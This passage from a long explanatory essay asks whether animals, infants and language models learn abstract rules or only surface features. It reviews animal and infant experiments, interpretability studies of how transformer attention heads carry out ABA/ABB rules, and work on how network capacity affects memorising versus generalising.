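They also trained a simple recurrent network, a type popular at the time that reads words one at a time and predicts the next. It could not tell the two kinds of test string apart. Each word had its own input unit, and training changed each word's links independently, so the network had learned nothing about "wo" or "fe". The learner with pair units had the same problem with CC.

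One possible reply from network modellers was to make the input units stand for features of sound. A new syllable made of familiar features would then not be wholly new to the network. Marcus and colleagues accept that such a network could pass their first experiment, but not the other two, where the features heard in training did not help. Another reply was to change the network itself. Dienes, Altmann and Gao had already built one that could learn a second artificial language faster if it had the same structure as the first. But it needed examples of acceptable sentences in the second language, and the infants had none.

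The most important reply for associative accounts is that infants had heard speech for seven months before the experiment, whereas the network had no prior training.

 

In later work, Marcus and colleagues (2007) found that infants generalised such patterns from syllables but not from musical tones, instrument sounds or animal noises. Experience mattered, because infants who heard the pattern in speech first could then recognise it in the other sounds. A mechanism that extracts rules from any input should not require prior exposure to speech.

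The original paper is also more moderate than its reputation as an attack on neural networks. It criticizes the designs popular at the time and points to a less well-known network by Hummel and Holyoak that represents variables explicitly. The remaining disagreement is whether designers have to build variables into a network or training can produce them.

### The opposites rule in rats, pigeons and people

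Maes, De Filippo and colleagues (2015), in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, used a task in which surface matching and the rule predict opposite responses. Write A+ for a trial on which responding to stimulus A brings a reward and A− for one on which it doesn't. The animals learned two problems at once:

- A+, B+, AB−
- C−, D−, CD+

In both problems, a pair has the opposite outcome from its members, but an animal can master the trials without learning this rule. If A and B each have a strength of 1 and the unit for the pair AB has a strength of −2, AB totals 0. If C and D each have a strength of 0 and the unit for CD has a strength of 1, CD totals 1. These strengths produce the correct response on every trained trial.

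The experimenters then trained two new stimuli, E and F, separately and tested the pair EF for the first time.

| Group | New training | Test | Surface matching predicts | Opposites rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 rats | E+, F+ | EF | Respond | Don't respond |
| 12 rats | E−, F− | EF | Don't respond | Respond |

In the worked example, E and F each have a strength of 1 after E+ and F+ training, and the unit for EF is still at 0. The total is 2, so the learner should respond vigorously to EF. A rat trained only on A+, B+, AB− might hold back on EF because it had learned that pairs are not rewarded. Training on both problems guards against this, because with CD+ included, pairs are rewarded half the time.

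The stimuli were sounds and lights, and the rats pressed a lever for water. They could tell rewarded from unrewarded trials by the fourth day, and they had 36 days of training before the test. On the first EF trial, the rats trained with E+ and F+ pressed about 34 times more in 30 seconds than the others. None of the 24 rats met the criterion for using the rule.

For the pigeons, the stimuli were Chinese characters, and the response was a peck to the left or right. This design tested single characters as well as pairs, and it avoided a weakness of the rat experiment, where a rat that doesn't press might simply have learned nothing about E and F. For half of the birds or so, the correct sides were as follows, with the rest having left and right swapped:

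| Trained | New at test | Correct by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, B left; AB right | | |
| C, D right; CD left | | |
| E, F right | EF | Left |
| GH left | G, H | Right |
| IJ right | I, J | Left |
| K, L left | KL | Right |

All six pigeons that reached the test responded as surface matching predicts. They were right on 63% to 81% of familiar trials but only 6% to 38% of new ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They had also scored below chance when they first moved from the AB problem to the CD problem, as if they had learned something like "more on the screen means right".

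People did the same tasks in a single session, with coins or smiley faces as rewards. In the version modelled on the rats' task, 26 of 48 people followed the rule, and in the version modelled on the pigeons' task, 16 of 25 did. In the pigeon version, people found the second problem easier than the first, which suggests that they had carried the rule over.

The species clearly differed on this task, but the reason is less clear. Maes and colleagues matched the procedures closely, but the adults had met the idea of opposites many times before and had language, which Gentner (2021) considers an important support for human relational learning. The rule is also difficult. Almost half of the people did not use it, and in earlier work, people who had mastered the trained problems fell back on surface matching while doing another mental task. The animals saw only one complete problem of each kind,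 so a rat could hardly tell whether the opposites relation mattered or was a coincidence of those two problems. In other experiments, rats have generalised simple sequences, so it would be wrong to conclude that they cannot follow any rule.

### Harlow's learning sets

Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of small problems. In each, a monkey chose between two objects, such as a cube and a cylinder, and the same one always hid the reward. After a block of trials, Harlow brought in two new objects. At first the monkeys took many trials to settle on the right object. In later blocks they chose correctly on the second trial more than 95% of the time, according to *Structure learning in action* (Braun, Mehring and Wolpert, 2010). The first trial has to be a guess, but its result shows which object is right, whether or not the monkey picked it.

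Harlow called what the monkeys had acquired a learning set, and thought that it connected the behaviourists' slow trial and error with the sudden insight that the Gestalt psychologists emphasised. The monkeys may have learned the rule "stay with the object that was rewarded and otherwise switch", but an additive learner can behave the same way if it learns fast enough. Suppose every new object starts with a strength of 0.5 and the learning rate η in the Rescorla–Wagner rule is 1. If the first choice is rewarded, its strength rises to 1 and the learner stays with it. If it isn't rewarded, its strength falls to 0 and the learner switches to the other object, which is still at 0.5. The learner is then always right on the second trial with each new pair, without representing any relation between the objects.

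So over hundreds of problems, the monkeys might have acquired a higher learning rate, or learned where to look and what to ignore. Braun and colleagues distinguish a general increase in learning speed, which can make new tasks easier, from learning the structure that the tasks share. To separate the two, they trained people to reach for targets while a computer distorted the apparent movement of the hand. People who had practised with many different rotations adapted quickly to a new rotation. People who had practised with random mixtures of rotation, stretching and shearing did no better than beginners, although their practice had included plenty of rotation. A general increase in learning speed would have helped both groups, but varied practice helped only the group whose examples had one simple thing in common.

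### How many pictures an animal needs

Wright, Katz and their colleagues varied the number of training pictures. A monkey or pigeon saw two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. It had to touch or peck the lower picture if the two pictures were the same, and the rectangle if they were different. Training began with eight pictures. Once an animal had learned these, the experimenters tested it on new pictures, each used in only one test trial. They then enlarged the training set to 16, 32, 64 and so on, testing again along the way.

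Accuracy on new pictures rose with the size of the training set. Pigeons trained on eight pictures showed no transfer. Rhesus and capuchin monkeys did as well on new pictures as on old ones by the time the set reached 128 pictures, and pigeons did so by the time it reached 256.

By then the animals had also had far more practice. To test whether practice was responsible, the experimenters trained another group of pigeons for just as long on only the original eight pictures and tested them at the same points. These pigeons never transferred. The one monkey trained this way improved on its second and third tests and then fell back to chance, which nobody has explained. Little can be concluded from one monkey, but the pigeon result is strong evidence that the growing variety of pictures produced the transfer.

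Variety also made the task harder to learn. In an earlier matching experiment, pigeons trained on two pictures reached the required accuracy after somewhat more than 1,000 trials, while pigeons trained on 152 pictures needed about 27,000. Only the pigeons trained on 152 pictures could match new ones. Comparing scores early in training would have wrongly suggested that the two-picture group was more able.

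There is no fixed number of training pictures at which the rule appears. Pigeons that had to peck the sample 20 times learned to match new pictures after training on only three, but Colombo and Scarf report that two were too few even with 20 pecks. In the same/different task, eight pictures and 20 pecks were not enough. An early study described in *Avian Visual Cognition* trained pigeons on 210 pictures for nearly 20,000 trials, yet they scored only 62% on unfamiliar pictures, against more than 80% on familiar ones. The size of the first training set also seems to matter. According to *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2015), pigeons that begin with 32 or 64 pictures may end up needing fewer than pigeons that begin with a small set, because habits formed on a small set carry over and interfere with later learning.

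Sceptics have a simpler explanation for the successful transfers. The pigeon sees one picture before the other in these tasks, so it might peck the lower picture whenever it looks familiar from a moment ago. *Same/Different Concept Learning* (2006) describes tests of this explanation. Pigeons that no longer had to peck the first picture still transferred fully. So did pigeons that had to compare a picture with one shown up to 30 seconds earlier, which prevented them from using how the two pictures look side by side. The first result makes the familiarity explanation less likely, but the second doesn't, because a pigeon relying on familiarity would also be using its memory of a recent picture.

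### What animals say about capacity

Bugallo's third step is that learners capture abstract relations because they have greater capacity. The experiments on training pictures varied the number of pictures while the pigeon's brain stayed the same. A pigeon that failed after eight pictures had the capacity to learn the relation, because similar pigeons learned it with 256, so at least in this case the pigeon failed because it had trained with too few pictures.

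The usual explanation of the effect is that animals memorise displays when there are few pictures, and compare the pictures when there are so many displays that comparing is easier. If that is right, an animal with a better memory for displays should need more pictures before it stops memorising, so greater capacity would delay comparison rather than promote it. None of these experiments measured memory in a way that would test this, and an animal presumably still needs some minimum capacity to compare two pictures. But the capacity to store items and the capacity to represent relations may well be different things, and if we treat them as one, we can't predict whether a bigger brain will make an animal more or less likely to follow a rule.

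Comparisons between species are only useful if the training was similar, which rules out most of them. The experiments on same and different come closest to meeting this condition. Clark's nutcrackers, members of the crow family, did the same task as pigeons and monkeys, with the same sequence of picture sets. Their accuracy on new pictures rose by roughly equal amounts each time the set doubled, and matched their accuracy on old pictures when the set reached somewhere between 64 and 128 pictures. Magpies reached that point at 128, according to *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* (2017). So two bird species needed about as many pictures as two monkey species with much larger and differently organised brains. The training still differed between species. Pigeons had to peck the first picture 20 times and rhesus monkeys had to touch it 10 times, while capuchins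 did not have to touch it. Rhesus monkeys learned the relation from fewer pictures when they had to touch the first one.

Colombo and Scarf conclude from cases like this that nonhuman vertebrates differ only in how carefully an experimenter must arrange the conditions to bring out these abilities, not in which of them they have. Pigeons trained with three pictures and 20 pecks transferred a matching rule as well as monkeys trained with two pictures and one response, and failed on the same kind of new shapes. Their general conclusion is hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on the conditions. The matching results do not have this problem, because the experimenters changed the conditions and the pigeons succeeded.

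### Small fish and honeybees

If small learners can only match surface features, this limit should be clearest in animals with the smallest brains. In *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure*, Gjinaj, Dadda and Miletto Petrazzini (2025) trained guppies for 20 days at 12 trials a day. The fish chose the matching stimulus 57% of the time with two colours, 58% with two shapes and 62% with 12 shapes. These scores are above chance, but the researchers never tested the fish with new stimuli and do not claim that the fish learned the relation. Guppies can recognise dozens of other guppies, so they may have been able to memorise the displays even with 12 shapes.

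Aellen, Siebeck and Bshary (2022), in *Cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus perform above chance in a "matching-to-sample" experiment*, used each symbol in only one trial so that the fish could not succeed by memorising symbols. Six wrasse had up to 200 trials each and chose correctly 57% of the time. Four met the criterion for having learned, but a fish could also do so by guessing. One way to meet it was to get at least 9 of 10 trials right in a session. A guessing fish has about a 1% chance of doing that in any one session and about a 19% chance of doing it at least once in 20, and the two other ways to qualify raise its chance of passing further. Two of the four scored well again in the next session.

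The larger difficulty is that the wrasse did not improve, whereas a fish that was learning to match should do better in its second hundred trials than in its first. Aellen and colleagues suggest that the fish may have started with a slight preference for the symbol they saw twice. Rewarding the odd symbol instead would test this, because a fish with that preference should then score below chance. Goldfish and zebrafish have learned matching tasks, while archerfish and a cichlid have not, but the training differed too much to rank the species.

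Honeybees have done better. Avarguès-Weber, d'Amaro and colleagues (2014), in *Conceptualization of relative size by honeybees*, trained 26 bees to choose either the larger or the smaller of two yellow shapes. The shapes came in six sizes, from 1 to 6 cm across. The correct choice offered sugar water and the wrong one bitter quinine. A 3 cm square could be right on one visit and wrong on the next, so bees could not succeed by learning that one size was good. After 80 choices, they picked correctly between two new sizes, 2.5 and 4.5 cm, 73% of the time. Ten of the bees then saw blue stars and chose correctly 61% to 64% of the time. The other 16 saw violet stars and performed at chance, probably because bees detect shape with their green receptor, and violet barely stands out from the grey background to that receptor.

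The unsolved problem is that reward history could also explain the bees' choices. For bees trained to choose the smaller shape, 2 cm shapes were right 80% of the time, 3 cm shapes 60%, 4 cm shapes 40% and 5 cm shapes 20%. A bee that had learned only how often each size was rewarded would prefer a 2.5 cm shape to a 4.5 cm one. Avarguès-Weber and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and consider it unlikely, but the proof about additive learners shows why it is hard to dismiss. Although a learner cannot tell same from different by adding up strengths, it will always choose the smaller thing if it gives smaller things higher strengths and picks the stronger one. This preference would carry over to blue stars as long as the bee's strengths depended on size more than on colour and shape.

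Matching is therefore the better test, and bees have passed it. Gjinaj and colleagues describe an experiment in which bees learned to match blue with blue and yellow with yellow, then matched black-and-white gratings, vertical or horizontal, that they had not seen in the task before. Bees trained on gratings could also match colours. Colours and gratings have little in common, so similarity between old and new stimuli is a poor explanation for the transfer. Memorising displays or linking particular items would not have helped the bees with new stimuli either.

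A bee might still do this with a single association. Suppose its nervous system detects whether it has just seen an item, whatever the item is. The bee then only has to link "just seen" with sugar to match colours, gratings or anything else it can recognise. Bees have also learned to choose the item that differs from the sample, which rules out a fixed liking for what they have just seen, but they could do this by linking "just seen" with no sugar. Such a bee does follow the matching rule, since its choice depends on the relation between the sample and the options. But the detector is what would let it apply the rule to any item, and if the detector evolved, the bee is not an associative learner in the sense of starting with no built-in rules. To be evidence against the claim that small associative learners can only match surface features, the bee would have to have learned the detector too.

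## How a language model carries out an abstract rule

A honeybee that matches colours might rely on a detector for whatever it has just seen, but researchers cannot tell from its choices alone whether that detector evolved or was learned. Language models are easier to investigate. Their parameters start as random numbers, and researchers can record what a model computes as it reads a prompt, change part of that computation, and see how the prediction changes. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this with ABA and ABB strings, mainly using Llama-3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that anyone can download from Meta. They gave it two complete examples and the start of a third, all made of randomly chosen tokens, and it supplied the right last token 95% of the time.

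### Queries, keys and values

Llama is a transformer, as are most large language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the prompt. At first the vector represents little more than the token itself. Each layer then adds something to it, and the last token's final vector determines the prediction. Attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. Llama-3.1 70B has 64 attention heads in each of its 80 layers.

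For each position in the prompt, a head computes three short vectors, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the position's current vector by three tables of learned parameters. Queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, and values are what it copies. To update a position, the head compares that position's query with the key of every position so far, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. It then turns these scores into weights:

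weight of position j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all positions so far

The head's output is the average of the values, weighted this way. If three positions score 4, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so the output is almost entirely the first value. The weights always sum to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no key matches. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied heads that look up the right label for a sentence from labelled examples in the prompt. When no label had appeared twice, these heads attended to the very beginning of the prompt, and the model favoured no label.

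Because a head multiplies queries by keys, it can tell whether two tokens are the same, which an additive learner cannot do. Suppose every token's vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, and the head uses these vectors unchanged as queries and keys. Two copies of the same token then score 1, and two different tokens score 0. The scores of AA and BB add up to 2 and those of AB and BA add up to 0, whereas for the additive learner these two sums are always equal. Even if C never appeared in any training pair, CC scores 1 and CD scores 0, as long as the model has a vector for C.

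The transformer's designers built in this multiplication. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it gives the network a ready-made way to compare tokens, and that keeping values separate from keys lets a head match on one thing and copy another. So a transformer has more built in than a bare set of links does. But the design doesn't specify that a head should compare the first and third items of a string, or what should happen if they match, so training has to produce both.

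### Why ordinary induction heads fail on ABA

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the vector at "sat" records that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches the key at "sat", and the head copies "sat" forward. A 2024 survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, calls these two steps prefix matching and copying.

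Induction heads already go beyond surface matching, since they can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens that never occurred in training. Small models also rely on them heavily. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads in models that were learning artificial token sequences from the prompt. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance, so it presumably had some other way to do part of the task. Switching off equal numbers of other heads made little difference.

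But an induction head cannot complete "wo fe" after "ga ti ga" and "li na li", because "fe" has not appeared earlier. Yang and colleagues put a "^" between items, so their prompts end in a token that has appeared before. One of their prompts has three lines: "iac ^ ilege ^ iac", "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest" and "ks ^ ixe ^". The five earlier "^" tokens are followed by "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe", but the right answer is "ks". A head that matched the last two tokens, "ixe ^", would find no earlier match.

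### One prompt through three kinds of head

Yang and colleagues found that Llama gets from this prompt to "ks" in three stages.

Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act at the third item of each complete example. At the second "iac", the query mostly reflects which token is there, and the head attends to the first "iac". But the value at the first "iac" mostly reflects that it comes first in its example. The head therefore adds, in effect, "same as the first item" to the second "iac", and it adds much the same thing to the second "ptest". Yang and colleagues describe this as giving both tokens the role A. In an ABB prompt, the heads attend to the second item of each example and give the third item the role B.

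Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the final "^", where the model has to predict the next item. They attend to the third items, "iac" and "ptest", which now carry the role A, and copy that role forward as the prediction. The heads find these items mainly by their position in the example. They could instead have used the role of the preceding item, just as an ordinary induction head uses the preceding token. Both explanations make the same prediction for three-item strings, so Yang and colleagues used longer patterns such as ABCB to distinguish them.

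The model still has to turn the role A into a token. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, also act at the final "^". Their queries mostly reflect the predicted role, and they attend to "ks", the A item of the unfinished example. The value there is the token itself, so the model predicts "ks". Computer scientists call this indirection. A spreadsheet formula that refers to cell A1 likewise uses whatever the cell contains.

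In these prompts, A is always the first item and B always the second, so the heads may be passing along an item's position in the string rather than anything like the algebraic symbol A. This makes little difference to the question of rule-following, because "copy whatever stands first" is also a relation that holds for any items.

Retrieval only works if the model has marked "ks" as the A item. Yang and colleagues did not test how it does this, but assumed a mechanism from *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). In one example, Feng and Steinhardt told models that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, then asked which city each person lives in. They found that the model marks each pair with its own binding identifier, made up of two vectors. It adds one vector to its representation of the person and the other to its representation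 of the country, so "Alice" and "France" carry the first identifier and "Bob" and "Thailand" carry the second. To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the country with Bob's identifier.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the identifiers. Swapping only the two people's identifiers, or only the two countries', reduced accuracy from at least 99% to between 0% and 3%. Swapping both made the pairs match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors barely changed accuracy. Moving the names or countries to different positions also had little effect, so the identifiers are not just records of position. In one question-answering task, however, the model used a different mechanism.

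### What patching and ablation can establish

The main evidence for the three stages comes from patching, which means recording part of a model's activity on one prompt and inserting it while the model processes another. Yang and colleagues paired the ABA prompt above with an ABB prompt made of the same tokens: "ilege ^ iac ^ iac", "yi ^ ptest ^ ptest" and "ixe ^ ks ^". Both prompts have the same third items and the same correct answer, "ks". They recorded a head's output at the third items of the ABB prompt and inserted it at the third items of the ABA prompt. If the head conveys only the token's identity, nothing should change. If it conveys the token's role, the model should treat the ABA prompt as ABB and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts.

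They scored each head by how much the patch raised the model's output score for "ixe" relative to "ks". A rise of 1 multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 2.7. They found the symbol abstraction heads by patching at the third items, and the symbolic induction heads by patching at the final "^". To find the retrieval heads, they used two prompts with the same rule but with "ks" and "ixe" swapped in the last line. Relatively few heads passed the statistical test in each case, and the three sets were largely separate.

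Patching can show that the model uses information in a head's output, but not that the head computed that information, since the head might only be relaying it. The patch must also have a narrow enough target to be informative. Gao and Gao had a model learn from its prompt to label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". They swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, then patched the resulting keys and values at the label tokens into the model's run on the original prompt. Patching every layer exactly reversed the model's preference, but they point out that this must happen in any transformer, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. The experiment is therefore informative only when it patches some layers but not all.

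Another limitation is that patching between two prompts can find only what differs between them. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) repeated Yang and colleagues' analysis in three smaller models. In Gemma 2-2B, Google's model with 2 billion parameters, accuracy on ABA was 17% after one example and 99% after ten. Patching all three kinds of head from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy to 88%. Wessel thinks the remaining gap probably comes from heads that support both rules equally, which this method cannot detect.

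Ablation means removing a component to see whether the model needs it. Yang and colleagues removed the heads of each kind one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to do the same damage. This is good evidence that the model needs these heads for the task, but not that the heads are specialised for rules, since removing them might also damage any other task that involves copying.

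Ablation can also wrongly suggest that heads don't matter, because removing a few may have little effect when many contribute to the same function. In Gao and Gao's models, about twenty heads carried the class of each sentence to the label after it. Together they accounted for 64% to 92% of the effect, but none accounted for more than 5%, and removing six of them did no more harm than removing six random heads from the same layers.

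### Function vectors

Symbolic induction heads, which work on roles instead of tokens, seem to be mostly different heads from ordinary induction heads. Yang and colleagues gave every head in Llama a second score, for how well it continued a repeated sequence of random tokens. Its correlation with the symbolic induction score was only 0.13 in the first version of their paper and 0.11 in the revised one. However, they mention evidence that heads of a related kind often develop out of ordinary induction heads during training.

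Those related heads produce function vectors. To make a function vector, researchers average the outputs of certain heads over many prompts that involve the same task, and add the averages together. Adding this vector to the model's activity on a new prompt can make the model do the task without examples. Heads' contributions to function vectors correlated with their symbolic induction scores at 0.82 in the first version and 0.86 in the revised one, so the heads that produce function vectors and the symbolic induction heads seem to be largely the same.

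Wessel tested directly whether a function vector can replace the output of the symbolic induction heads by giving Gemma only an unfinished string, with no examples to indicate the rule. The model followed ABA 1% of the time without the function vector for ABA and 86% of the time with it. Removing the symbolic induction heads lowered the 86% to 65%, and removing the retrieval heads lowered it to 13%. For ABB, the vector worked equally well with and without the symbolic induction heads. So the vector can largely replace their output, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the vector into a token. However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25. At its original strength, it raised accuracy on ABA only to 2%, which suggests that it leaves out much of what ten examples provide.

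Function vectors are also less abstract than their name implies. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found that the two vectors had almost nothing in common. Other vectors were more stable across formats, but these were not the ones driving the model's answers. The signal that makes a model apply a rule may therefore work for any token and still depend heavily on the question's format.

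### Traces of the particular tokens

The roles in Llama are not perfectly abstract either. Yang and colleagues compared a head's outputs across prompts and found them somewhat more alike when the prompts shared tokens, which should not happen if the outputs represented only roles. But the role was still easy to separate from the rest. A simple decoder, trained to read A or B from the heads' outputs, was right more than 98% of the time on prompts made entirely of tokens it had not seen.

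Wessel measured how much the leftover token information matters by patching the symbolic induction heads' outputs from ten-example ABA prompts into one-example ABA prompts, with either matching or completely different tokens. If these heads conveyed only the role, the two patches would work equally well.

| Model | Accuracy without patch | Patch from matching tokens | Patch from different tokens |
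|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |

In Llama 3.1-8B, the signal worked just as well with new tokens. It kept about two-thirds of its effect in Gemma and about half in Qwen. The signal is most abstract in Llama, the largest of the three models, but it is less abstract in Qwen, which has 4 billion parameters, than in Gemma, which has 2 billion. A comparison of three models from three developers is weak evidence about the effect of size.

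If token identity interferes with the roles, a model should fail more often with some tokens than with others, even when the rule is the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why both people and language models reason better about some subjects than others when the logical form does not change. They also found that the heads' outputs fitted the pattern expected of pure roles less well when Llama answered wrongly. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation with that pattern was 0.63 on correct trials and 0.49 on errors. That fits the prediction, but a better test would be whether the same tokens cause errors again in new prompts.

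### Smaller and larger models

Bugallo's account suggests that the mechanism for following rules should appear only in large models. Yang and colleagues looked for it in 13 models ranging from 124 million to 72 billion parameters. The nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, which have at least 2 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after ten examples, and each had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models, which have at most 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly. They had few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

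A threshold between 1.5 and 2 billion parameters would fit these results, but the models also differ in age and training data. Yang and colleagues say the mechanisms may depend on model size or the amount of data. Wessel found all three kinds of head in Gemma, the 2-billion-parameter model, after a single example, when its answers were still usually wrong. More examples added few new heads but strengthened the signal from the existing ones by up to eight times. So the model had already learned the mechanism in pretraining, and the examples in the prompt mainly activated it.

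Comparisons within one family of models are more useful, because such models usually have similar designs and training data. Gao and Gao found the same parts of the labelling mechanism in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models were better at following examples whose labels contradict the ordinary meanings of words, and certain heads had more influence on how much those meanings counted. Feng and Steinhardt found binding identifiers in every sufficiently large model of two families, and the mechanism became more reliable with scale. The results suggest that size helps a model apply a relation despite competing associations, or apply it more consistently. Neither study shows that models rely on surface matching until they reach some large size.

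Li and Webb trained networks with the design of GPT-2 Small on only ABA and ABB strings, and these networks developed symbol abstraction heads, though not the other two kinds. GPT-2's failure therefore also does not show that its networks were too small for the missing heads. Capacity might still matter, because the networks trained only on these strings could use all of theirs for one task, while GPT-2 had to learn to predict ordinary text as well.

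## How capacity affects memorising and rule learning

Extra parameters can give a network the units it needs to carry out a rule, but they also let it store examples one by one, which can make the rule unnecessary. They also change how many passes through the training data the network needs to learn each solution. A larger network could therefore be either more or less likely to learn a rule, which complicates Bugallo's account, in which greater size moves a network from surface matching to the rule.

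### Measuring capacity in bits

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training networks on many random strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn from a set of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string carries 704. After training a network, they calculated how many bits someone would still need to write the strings down with the help of its predictions, and subtracted this from the original total to get the amount stored. This amount is zero if the network gives every token a probability of 1 in 2,048, and equals the original total if the network is certain of every correct token. At about 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a million parameters can store about 5,100 strings.

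The networks behind this figure had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues also tried 32 bits per parameter instead of 16, which raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are all lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to pack the data. Changalidis and Härmä (2025), in *Capacity Matters*, came across a likely case of this when they trained small transformers on facts from a medical database. One network learned 46,811 of 50,000 facts. The same design learned 86,776 when given 100,000, so it should have had room for the 3,189 it had missed, and Changalidis and Härmä could not explain why it missed them. They also found that longer vectors sped up learning while extra layers did not, which is another reason to treat parameter count as only a rough guide to capacity.

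Unlike random strings, ordinary text contains patterns that help predict new text. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on web pages, the networks with small training sets mostly memorised them. Predictions of new text got worse as the training set approached the network's capacity, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. One explanation they mention is that a network without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages. Networks with the largest training sets were hardly any better at completing passages they had trained on than passages they had never seen.

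This is almost the reverse of Bugallo's third step, since the networks began to generalise when they had too little capacity for their data. But it is compatible with larger models doing better if the data grow too.

### When a rule is cheaper than a table

The idea that a learner short of space should prefer rules has a precise form, called minimum description length. The best account of some data is the one that minimises

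bits to describe the network + bits to describe the data, given the network

A network that follows a correct rule may explain all the data, as a network that stores a table does, but with a much shorter description.

Whether a rule takes fewer bits to store than a table depends on the number of items. For the infants' sixteen ABA strings, recording the last syllable of each string takes 32 bits, because picking one of four syllables takes 2 bits. A table that gives only the ending for each of the four opening syllables takes 8 bits. It is hard to see how "repeat the first syllable" could be written in fewer than 8 bits, so the table is probably shorter than the rule for these strings. With 1,000 possible opening syllables, the same kind of table takes about 10,000 bits, while the rule takes no more than before.

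Ordinary training, however, lowers only the second part of the sum, the error on the data, and does not penalise a longer description of the network. Gradient descent could not reduce the description length directly anyway, because that length jumps up and down as the parameters change and so has no slope to follow. For instance, a weight of 1/10 has a shorter description than a weight of 1117/50,000, even though 1/10 is the larger number.

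Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested what happens when gradient descent starts from a network that already has the rule. One of their tasks was to predict strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which a very small network can do by counting. The network drifted from its starting point during training, which should not have happened if training selected rules. The description of the training data shrank by less than 3 bits, from 1,532.3 to 1,529.5, while the description of the weights grew from 274 bits to 5,524.

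This happened because the rule did not give quite the lowest error on the training data. In any finite sample, some string lengths turn up a little too often by chance, and a network can lower its training error by fitting these deviations. The growth in description length exaggerates the change, since a weight that moves slightly off a simple fraction takes many more digits to write. On new strings, the network's error rose only from 0.1% to 0.2% above the lowest possible. Penalties on large weights, which engineers use to encourage generalisation, made things worse. In a task with matching brackets, one such penalty raised the error from 0.8% to 5% above the lowest possible.

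Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had already found that the correct solution to one such task was not an optimum of the usual training objectives but became one when they used description length. Abudy and colleagues replaced gradient descent with an evolutionary search, which mutated a population of networks and kept those with the lowest total description length. This search generally preserved the correct networks or found shorter ones that did almost as well.

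So Bugallo's fourth step, in which training selects the rule, describes this evolutionary search better than it describes gradient descent. But the networks were tiny, and most of the drift under gradient descent was slight. The experiments show only that training does not keep a network at an exact rule, not that it leads to surface matching.

### A network with 1,460 parameters

If spare capacity lets a network memorise problems instead of learning the rule, a small network might do better on new problems than a large one. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, tested this with addition and subtraction of the digits 0 to 9, which makes 200 problems. They held out the four that combine 5 and 7 (5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5) and trained transformers of several sizes on the other 196. Starting with vectors of length 1, they had to increase the length to 14 before a network could learn the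 arithmetic. That network had 1,460 parameters and solved each of the four held-out problems on all ten attempts. Networks with 5,260, 19,940 and 10.6 million parameters got the trained problems right, but each failed all 40 attempts at the held-out ones.

The order reversed on 50 sentences about capital cities, which have no rule to find. The smallest network recalled 8% of the sentences, and the larger ones recalled all of them. Barron and White repeated the experiments with the same regularisation settings for every network and got the same pattern. They also trained the largest network on arithmetic for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000, and it still solved none of the held-out problems.

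This is the opposite of what Bugallo's account predicts, but the evidence for it is weak. All four held-out problems involve the same two digits, so they are close to one test repeated 40 times. Barron and White also tested each network every 250 steps and reported its best score. That score included the held-out problems, so they helped determine when the small network looked best. The larger networks had the same advantage and still failed, although the one with 5,260 parameters got a couple of the additions right early on and later got them wrong.

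The small network had also not learned addition as people know it. Barron and White tested it on problems with numbers up to 19, leaving out the single-digit ones, and it got none of the additions and fewer than 5% of the subtractions right. They call its success a narrow extrapolation.

The small network may have had enough room to memorise the answers. They run from −9 to 18, so each takes less than 5 bits to record, and all 196 take less than 1,000. The network could hold about 5,300 bits at 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 1,100 at the lower estimate of 0.785. Both estimates come from larger networks and may not apply here. If they do, the network could have stored the answers, and perhaps it found the pattern because storing them would have taken longer.

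### A race between memorising and generalising

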